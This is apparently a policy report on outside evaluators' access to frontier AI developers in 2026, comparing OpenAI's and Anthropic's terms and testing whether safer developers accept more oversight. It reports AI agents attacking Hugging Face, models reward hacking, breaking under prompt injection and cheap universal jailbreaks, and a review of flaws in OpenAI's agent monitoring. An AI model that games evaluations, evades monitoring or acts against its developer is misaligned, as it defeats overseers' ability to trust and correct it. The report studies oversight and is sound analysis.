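OpenAI's terms for evaluators varied widely over the summer. At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' actions only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but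 that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from OpenAI's redactions.

They also admitted, unusually, that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting. This drawback of voluntary oversight would not appear in any contract. Even if a developer never threatens an evaluator, the evaluator knows that the developer can decline next time, and that other developers are watching.

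In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier work. They expected more transparency in future.

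### What METR received at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first arrangement with employee-like access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

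Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It could still demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR could publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covered.

Other evaluators got less access than METR. Reuters reports that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review.

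A trial period is reasonable when an evaluator is about to see information that could help someone build a weapon. But the trial period also makes SecureBio's future access depend on a company whose work it is judging. The lowest tier doesn't meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition of full editorial control.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that some critics mocked the idea that Accenture was qualified. Independence is also a problem, because Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to large businesses. The forum's letter rules out evaluators with significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should neither own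 equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it for money or operations. A sales partnership does not necessarily make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, so Faculty might meet Anthropic's standard but not the forum's.

#### The redacted November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. But the report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

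Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this report, whereas the terms it announced on 15 October allow redactions only in narrow categories. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained that the study was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it. The redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic broke its October terms. A better test will be how much METR can publish under those terms.

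In October, the French technology publication Clubic ran an article under a headline saying that Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). In the November study, METR could state its main conclusions freely but mostly couldn't show its evidence. Its report includes a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. This is more useful than a report that doesn't disclose its gaps, but readers still have to trust METR because they can't check its reasoning.

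### OpenAI's November agreements and the September pledge

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research would place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to check whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A second assessment, which had only preliminary agreement, would test OpenAI's monitoring.
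- Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire would study the internal workings of models during training.

OpenAI said assessors would have "deep access", including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where their task required it. The table compares the terms with what OpenAI had said in September.

| Matter | September | November |
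|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | "Employee-like access" | Selected models, code, data and records, depending on the task |
| Staff | No separate promise, but employees can normally talk to each other | Conversations mainly with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Scope | Company and assessor agree it beforehand | Separate agreed tasks; METR's is narrower than it had proposed |
| Findings | "Editorial independence" | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

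#### Systems and scope

OpenAI's footnote on METR's assessment acknowledged that it was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR could still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the selected training run. Mother Jones points out that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

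Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages may show which warnings a company dismissed before making the decisions in its formal records. They also contain much private and irrelevant material, so a company might reasonably offer searches on particular topics instead of full access.

#### Staff

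Von Arx also told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo is one that can, but if an employee not on the approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

That reply covers employees whom an assessor already wants to interview. It does little for an employee who knows about a problem the assessor hasn't heard of and wants to raise it without being identified to managers. METR had asked for private interviews with staff in its October proposal, and the AI Evaluator Forum made them a minimum condition in its letter.

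#### Publication

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for its two planned reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

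The rule could prevent an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to appear in documents. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes this less harmful, because careful readers could learn something from a string of refusals.

#### OpenAI's account and its critics

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, and to those most important for checking its safety claims. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and expected to deepen them. It also said they supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

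Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge, and took this as a sign of retreat. He still welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily, and thought the assessors were good choices. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose work looked to him like contracting because it was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But he also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

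Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak knew the earlier arrangements well from that role, but he was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety.

Anthropic is the best comparison for OpenAI because METR works with both companies. METR's staff have access to much of Anthropic, but at OpenAI they have access to only one training run and a possible second project. The publication rules are more similar. At each company, the evaluator reaches its own conclusions, the company can redact material, and the evaluator can tell readers something about the redactions. OpenAI's November terms therefore fall short of the September pledge mainly on access. They allow more publication than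 OpenAI's summer exercise with METR and Redwood did.

Neither arrangement has a public commitment to continue indefinitely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI would cover about one quarterly reporting period.

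### What the other developers have done since

By early December, none of Google, Meta and xAI had announced an embedded evaluator of its own. All three had signed an accord that promised independent evaluation but set no deadline for it.

Google had begun a different experiment in August, before the pledges. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presented tests that run in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, an evaluator can put secret questions to a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. This would address a developer's fear of leaks and also stop the developer from training a model on the questions. But the tests show only how the model responds to questions, whereas an embedded evaluator can also find out whether the company ignored an alarming result.

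xAI has given METR access to models for evaluation, according to METR, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. METR can work with only a few companies at once, so a company's absence from the list doesn't show that it refused.

Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets them decide whether to do so. There is no public agreement that gives an outside evaluator access to Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

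### Boards, committees and trusts

Some developers have created bodies within their own structure to restrain managers. These bodies can have more power than an outside evaluator, who only reports, but they usually have less firsthand information.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Nearly all the investors acting together could therefore weaken the trust, though an executive or a few investors could not.

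Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 and left that September, when the company made it independent of management. The committee can delay a model's release until OpenAI resolves its safety concerns. Outside evaluators have no such power at any of these companies.

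A board's formal powers can fail when it tries to use them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dismissal was not over a particular safety test, so it doesn't show how the new committee would fare in a dispute about one. But it fits Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, in which a chief executive who is hard to replace gets a board less able to challenge them.

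Google DeepMind has internal councils that review safety, but employees sit on them, so they are not independent of the company. Meta funds an independent Oversight Board, which judges decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not whether Meta's AI models are safe to release.

Even a strong committee depends on what managers tell it, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with boards. An evaluator would tell the committee facts that managers might leave out, and the committee could act on them.

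### Reasons developers give for limiting oversight

#### Secrecy

Developers mostly say they are protecting secrets. According to one of Reuters's sources, Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators discussed preventing leaks to rivals by having employees watch evaluators at work and by barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic also says that some information about its models could help malicious actors.

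The worry has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. METR says its precautions include six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

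Anthropic's refusal to show METR the design of its models fits this concern, since a competitor could copy a design. The design may still matter to an assessment, for example if it affects whether people can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's list of approved employees fits less well, because assessors already have access to sensitive code and OpenAI can redact their reports. The list might stop assessors from learning secrets they don't need, but it also keeps them from hearing about problems that nobody thought to include in their task.

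#### Competition

Anthropic said it redacted METR's November report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

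The redaction serves Anthropic's commercial interest and, if McCandlish is right, the public's. Outsiders can't tell which interest mattered more to Anthropic without seeing what it removed. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and say whether it agreed with METR. That would give the public a check on METR's reasoning without disclosing anything rivals could copy.

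Competition was also Anthropic's reason for weakening its pause pledge in February. The risk in that case was falling behind by pausing, as in the two-firm game, whereas the risk here is helping a rival catch up. A promise by every developer to pause would reduce the risk of falling behind but would not protect anyone's trade secrets.

#### Liability

No developer has publicly said that it limits evaluators because their findings might be used in court. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty in the European code comes closest. Anthropic excludes legally privileged information, which is an ordinary precaution because sharing it with an outsider can weaken the privilege.

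OpenAI has reason to be cautious because an assessor's report on further incidents could help California's lawsuit against it. The state sued in November, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". There is no evidence that the lawsuit influenced the November terms, but a company would be unlikely to announce such a motive.

#### Control

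Companies' wish to keep control usually appears in the terms they set, not in their explanations. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it. OpenAI says the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments. Both points explain why a company might start cautiously, but not why the company, rather than an independent body or the evaluators together, should decide when the cautious period ends.

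Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. A developer that chooses its evaluators and can end their access can influence them without editing their reports. METR and Redwood's admission about their Hugging Face report supports her claim. METR's harsh review of Anthropic in May shows that this influence has limits, at least for an evaluator that takes no payment from developers and raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August.

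### The record in early December 2026

Dates in the table show when an arrangement began or when the company or evaluator disclosed it. "Not found" means there is no public evidence of an arrangement, not that the company refused one. The European column gives the position in August 2025.

| Developer | Government testing before release | Outside evaluators with internal access | Evaluators' right to publish | EU Code of Practice | Independent safety body within the company |
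|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with the US institute since August 2024; also the UK institute | METR and Redwood, summer 2026; four assessors, November 2026 | Yes, after redactions; Apollo needs confirmation of what staff say (November 2026) | Signed | Safety and Security Committee, independent of management since September 2024 |
| Anthropic | Yes, with the US institute since August 2024 | METR, employee-like access, October 2026; others with less | METR: no company veto, limited redactions; lowest tier needs approval (October 2026) | Signed | Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 |
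| Google | UK institute had early access to Gemini 3, November 2025 | Took part in METR's pilot, February to March 2026; no embedded evaluator found | METR published its pilot report; other terms not found | Signed | Not found; internal councils only |
| Meta | Not found | Took part in METR's pilot, February to March 2026; no embedded evaluator found | METR published its pilot report; other terms not found | Refused, July 2025 | Not found for AI models; Oversight Board covers social media content |
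| xAI | Not found | Not found; has given METR access to models | Not found | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Not found |
| Microsoft | Not found | Not found | Not found | Signed | Not found |
| Mistral | Not found | Not found | Not found | Signed | Not found |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Not found; the US institute tested DeepSeek's models after release, September 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not on the list | Not found |

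## Whether frontier AI developers sort by risk

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have let outside evaluators examine risks inside the company. There is no public sign that xAI, Microsoft, Mistral or the Chinese developers have done so, but that doesn't mean they are more dangerous.

The hypothesis of reverse selection on gains is that the frontier developers whose systems or practices leave the most preventable harm are the least likely to accept outside oversight. It would be false if those developers accepted oversight at least as often as others. The weaker claim of favourable selection, that safer developers adopt oversight more often, could be true even if this one is false, as in the car-seat example.

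### What a fair test needs

A test of whether developers sort by risk needs, above all, a measure of risk that doesn't depend on oversight. If an index gives points for admitting outside testers, the companies that admit them will score as safer even if their products are just as dangerous. Counting incidents has the opposite bias, because outside investigators uncover incidents.

Researchers should also measure each developer's risk before it decides whether to adopt oversight, because oversight may change that risk. Adopters that look safer afterwards may not have been safer to begin with, since outsiders may have helped them fix their faults.

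Avertable harm is harder to measure than risk, and nobody has published an estimate of it for each developer. The available measures therefore provide direct evidence only about favourable selection.

There are also very few frontier developers. Suppose there are eight, of which four adopt oversight and four are high-risk. If adoption were unrelated to risk, each of the 70 possible sets of four adopters would be equally likely, and only one of them (1.4%) would contain only low-risk developers. Observing that set would be fairly strong evidence of sorting. But suppose one high-risk developer adopts and one low-risk developer declines. This can happen in 16 ways, so chance alone would produce sorting at least this strong in 17 of the 70 cases, or 24%.

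Imperfect sorting doesn't refute the hypothesis either. If each low-risk developer had a 75% chance of adopting oversight and each high-risk developer had a 25% chance, risk would strongly affect adoption, but all eight developers would sort perfectly only about one time in ten.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple signed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

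The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%, and Apple scored 13.3%. The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be favourable selection. The pattern has exceptions, such as Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but scored only 36.7%. A company may also have signed late only because the White House approached it late.

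The scores are partly circular, because companies earn four of the indicators directly by letting outsiders look for problems or by sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the information-sharing point, and they got it for the same agreements with the US testing institute that appear in the adoption record. But the gap between early and later signatories equals about seven indicators, so these four can explain at most a little over half of it.

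A more serious problem is that the scores measure what companies published, so a company got no point for a safe practice it hadn't documented publicly. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or visual models to watermark. All 16 companies in the study signed, so it can't compare them with companies that declined. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

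Among the frontier developers that signed, the scores match the adoption of external oversight only loosely. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3% and Meta 66.7%. Meta later took part in METR's pilot assessment, while Microsoft, which scored higher, has no comparable arrangement on the public record.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of the developers that have excluded outsiders. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights. The institute averaged the grades into an overall score, counting an A as 4.

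The table compares the results with each company's rank in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which covered eight companies. Zhipu is now called Z.ai.

| Developer | Rank, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for current harms, July 2026 | Evaluators with internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
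| Google | 3 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 6 | 1.32 | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 5 | 0.88 | C− | Not found |
| Alibaba | 8 | 0.87 | C− | Not found |
| xAI | 4 | 0.65 | F | Not found |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 0.47 | D− | Not found |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | Not found |

The four developers that admitted evaluators have the four highest overall scores for July 2026, which would happen by chance in one of 126 cases.

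This result is also the most circular, because half of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report faults. Companies also get credit for signing the European code of practice and for answering the institute's own survey. All four adopters and Z.ai answered the survey. For the first time, xAI did not, and in the same edition it fell from fourth place to seventh.

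The December 2025 ranking is a better test because it came out before METR's pilot in February and March 2026. Three of its top four firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined the pilot. Fourth-ranked xAI did not, while sixth-ranked Meta did. A match at least this close would occur by chance 24% of the time. The December ranking also gave credit for earlier outside testing, so even this modest fit probably overstates the support for the hypothesis.

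Meta's rise to fourth place shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of indicators. Between the two editions, its grades improved for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, although two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for part of the fall.

Current harms is the least circular area, because the grades depend mainly on models' safety test results, the strength of their safeguards and the harm they have reportedly caused. Sorting is weaker here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have the best grades, but Meta is behind Z.ai and Alibaba and level with DeepSeek. Chance would produce a fit at least this good in 6 of 126 cases, or just under 5%. The grades' incomplete coverage of harm makes this weaker evidence of sorting. One reviewer called the area "not a fully representative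 assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute agrees that it probably understates the true scale of harm.

Scores for companies' written safety frameworks don't solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave overall scores ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. The criteria include audits and independent oversight, and the scores reflect a company's written promises, whether or not it keeps them.

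### Testing the models without the developers' help

Testers can avoid much of this circularity by buying access to a model like any other customer and trying to make it misbehave. The developer then can't lower its measured risk by publishing more policies, or hide the risk by refusing to cooperate.

#### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.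 UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok and Gemini Flash had higher rates.

These results fit the record of embedded evaluators well, since only OpenAI and Anthropic have announced any. They fit METR's pilot less well, because Google took part and had the worst rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's flagship model, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra isn't quite fair to Google.

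The order changes completely with another kind of misbehaviour, giving in to prompt injection attacks. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Google looks like the safest developer on this test. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

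Results also change quickly between model generations. In a prompt injection competition that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. By the end of the year, newer Google models were the most resistant.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as organisations that trust it, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* says that Meta also uses its platform. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia came last on prompt injection despite helping to develop 12 of the benchmarks, which is evidence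 against simple favouritism. But a developer that already uses Gray Swan's tools may have trained its models to resist similar attacks, in which case outside testing would partly explain its good score.

A separate academic benchmark lends some support to the ranking on reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates varied sharply with how developers trained each model after its initial training, so one model's rate is a poor guide to how careful its developer is in general.

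#### The cost of breaking safeguards

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) may be the most useful measure for this question because it concerns harm to people who never bought the product. The research nonprofit tried to make four models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It looked for a "universal jailbreak", a reusable method that gets a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one.

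The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. They found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. For Grok, an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

FAR.AI published these results in July 2026. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose safeguards held, promised to admit embedded evaluators. The two whose safeguards broke have not done so. With only four developers, this match between safeguards and promises would occur by chance one time in six. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024, so their stronger safeguards may partly result from earlier oversight.

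FAR.AI's work is also the closest thing to evidence about avertable harm. Every weakness it found was to a known type of attack that other developers were already defending against. The harm from these weaknesses at xAI and Google is therefore avertable in principle. But FAR.AI found them without being invited into either company, so it is unclear how much an embedded evaluator would have added.

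#### How the measures compare

| Measure | Counts acceptance of oversight? | Fit with the adoption record |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Partly | Early signatories score higher, but no decliners to compare |
| Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | Yes | Perfect |
| Safety Index, overall, December 2025 | Yes | Two exceptions, Meta and xAI |
| Safety Index, current harms, July 2026 | Mostly not | Good, except for Meta |
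| Hazard Tracker, reward hacking | No, though some developers are clients | Good for embedded evaluators; Google is an exception for METR's pilot |
| Hazard Tracker, prompt injection | No, though some developers are clients | Google does best without an embedded evaluator |
| Cost of breaking safeguards | No | Perfect for embedded evaluators, but only four developers |

### Other explanations for the pattern

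#### Scrutiny produces disclosure

OpenAI would look like one of the most dangerous developers if researchers judged risk by counting serious incidents. But much of what the public knows about its agents' attack on Hugging Face comes from outside investigators whom OpenAI invited in. Developers that don't let investigators in may have had similar incidents that nobody reported.

The same difficulty favours adopters when a measure rewards openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed about how to grade the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

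#### Public failures lead to adoption

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate after the Hugging Face attack became public, and the September pledges followed a summer of incidents. The chemical industry similarly created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. If failures push developers to accept oversight, some of those that accept it will have recently proved dangerous, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

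This explains only part of the record. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and its pilot with four developers also came before that summer. A scandal also does not always lead to oversight. Reviewers for the Safety Index gave xAI an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI has still not announced any evaluators with internal access.

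#### Capable models attract evaluators

A model that misbehaves often may do little damage if it isn't very capable. Suppose developer A's model has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, while developer B's has a 50% chance of causing 10 units. The expected harm is 10 units for A and 5 for B. If an examiner could halve either risk, examining A would avert twice as much harm, even though B's model would score much worse on a safety benchmark.

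Anthropic shows how different these measures can be. It has the highest overall score in the Safety Index. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for them. When Anthropic released a safeguarded successor in June 2026, the US government ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. An outside check could therefore prevent a great deal of harm even at a developer with careful practices.

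The few available evaluators also have good reason to start with the most capable models, so some other developers may never have been asked.

#### Nationality and open release

All four adopters in the Safety Index are American. The other five are three Chinese developers, France's Mistral and xAI. xAI is the only American company in the index that has not admitted evaluators, and it has the lowest score of the five American companies. Chance would produce that match one time in five, so a comparison among American companies alone provides very little evidence of sorting by risk.

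The Future of Life Institute says Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because Chinese rules can require security assessments before release, with penalties that include fines and suspension of the service. But China has no binding national rules on frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so these assessments don't replace the oversight that METR or Apollo provides.

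Several of the companies without evaluators also let anyone download their models. A company that runs its own model can add filters around it, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. Open models may therefore do worse in Gray Swan's tests because of how their developers release them, whatever those developers think about outside inspection. These developers may also see less need to give evaluators access, since outsiders can already test their models.

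### Whether developers act on outside findings

Even if the riskiest developers do decline oversight, their refusal would make little difference to harm if developers ignored evaluators' findings anyway. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of what companies did after outside evaluations.

Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers judged that 211 of these were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

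For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some influence on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

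The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the person who found it. The rate may also be higher for evaluators a company invited than for academics who tested a public model on their own. The review ended in August 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their first embedded evaluators.

Still, the result affects any estimate of harm averted. In the earlier worked example, firms repair every defect an examiner finds, so oversight of the high-risk firm averts 15 units of harm. If the firm repaired only 14% of those defects, oversight would avert 2.1 units. Getting a reluctant developer to accept an examiner would then achieve much less than getting it to act on the findings. If developers differ in how they respond, oversight may not avert the most harm at the riskiest developer, because that developer may also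 be the most likely to ignore the examiner.

### How each version of the hypothesis fares

The evidence for favourable selection, in which lower-risk developers accept more oversight, is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted the most intrusive oversight and do well on most of the measures, including some that don't depend on their cooperation. xAI does badly on several and has accepted much less. But Google's results vary widely from test to test, Meta joined METR's pilot despite poor grades, and the comparison across countries reflects developers' nationality as much as their risk.

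There is little sign of adverse selection if risk means careless practice. Meta is the only adopter with consistently poor grades, and there is no evidence that it joined METR's pilot to improve its reputation by association. If risk instead means how much damage a developer's models could do, some of the riskiest developers have accepted the most oversight. But evaluators and governments seek out the most capable models, so this isn't evidence that those developers wanted oversight in order to look safe.

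No one has tested whether developers are less likely to adopt external oversight when it would prevent more harm, a pattern called reverse selection on gains. xAI fits this pattern best, because FAR.AI found easy ways to break Grok's safeguards that known defences could have stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence against it, since preventing even one serious failure of their most capable models might avert more harm than fixing many small faults elsewhere. Nobody can say which effect is larger without an estimate of what oversight would change at each developer.

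There is no direct evidence that developers refuse oversight because they know what an examiner would find. A developer with weak safeguards may be hiding the weakness, may not know about it, or may not care. Its refusal looks the same from outside in all three cases.

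## How mandates and incentives change who is overseen

Governments can bring reluctant firms under oversight without knowing why the firms refuse it. A mandate removes the firm's choice. Other policies leave the firm free to choose but change a quantity in the adoption inequality. For example, government contracts can raise the premium R, and compulsory insurance can raise λ, the share of the harm that the firm pays for.

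### Inspections that firms could not refuse

Compulsory inspections have a selection problem too. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they inspect look unusually dangerous beforehand. These workplaces may seem to improve afterward only because a run of bad luck has ended.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which removes this problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections in hazardous industries between 1996 and 2006. It compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

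Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries (medical care and lost wages) by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firm survival, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect. They valued the injuries each inspection prevented at about $355,000.

Employers could not decline these inspections, so the averages include firms that would never have volunteered. The averages don't show whether those firms improved more than the rest, because nobody recorded who would have volunteered. A regulator could find out by inviting every firm to request an inspection and then inspecting a random sample, whether or not those firms asked.

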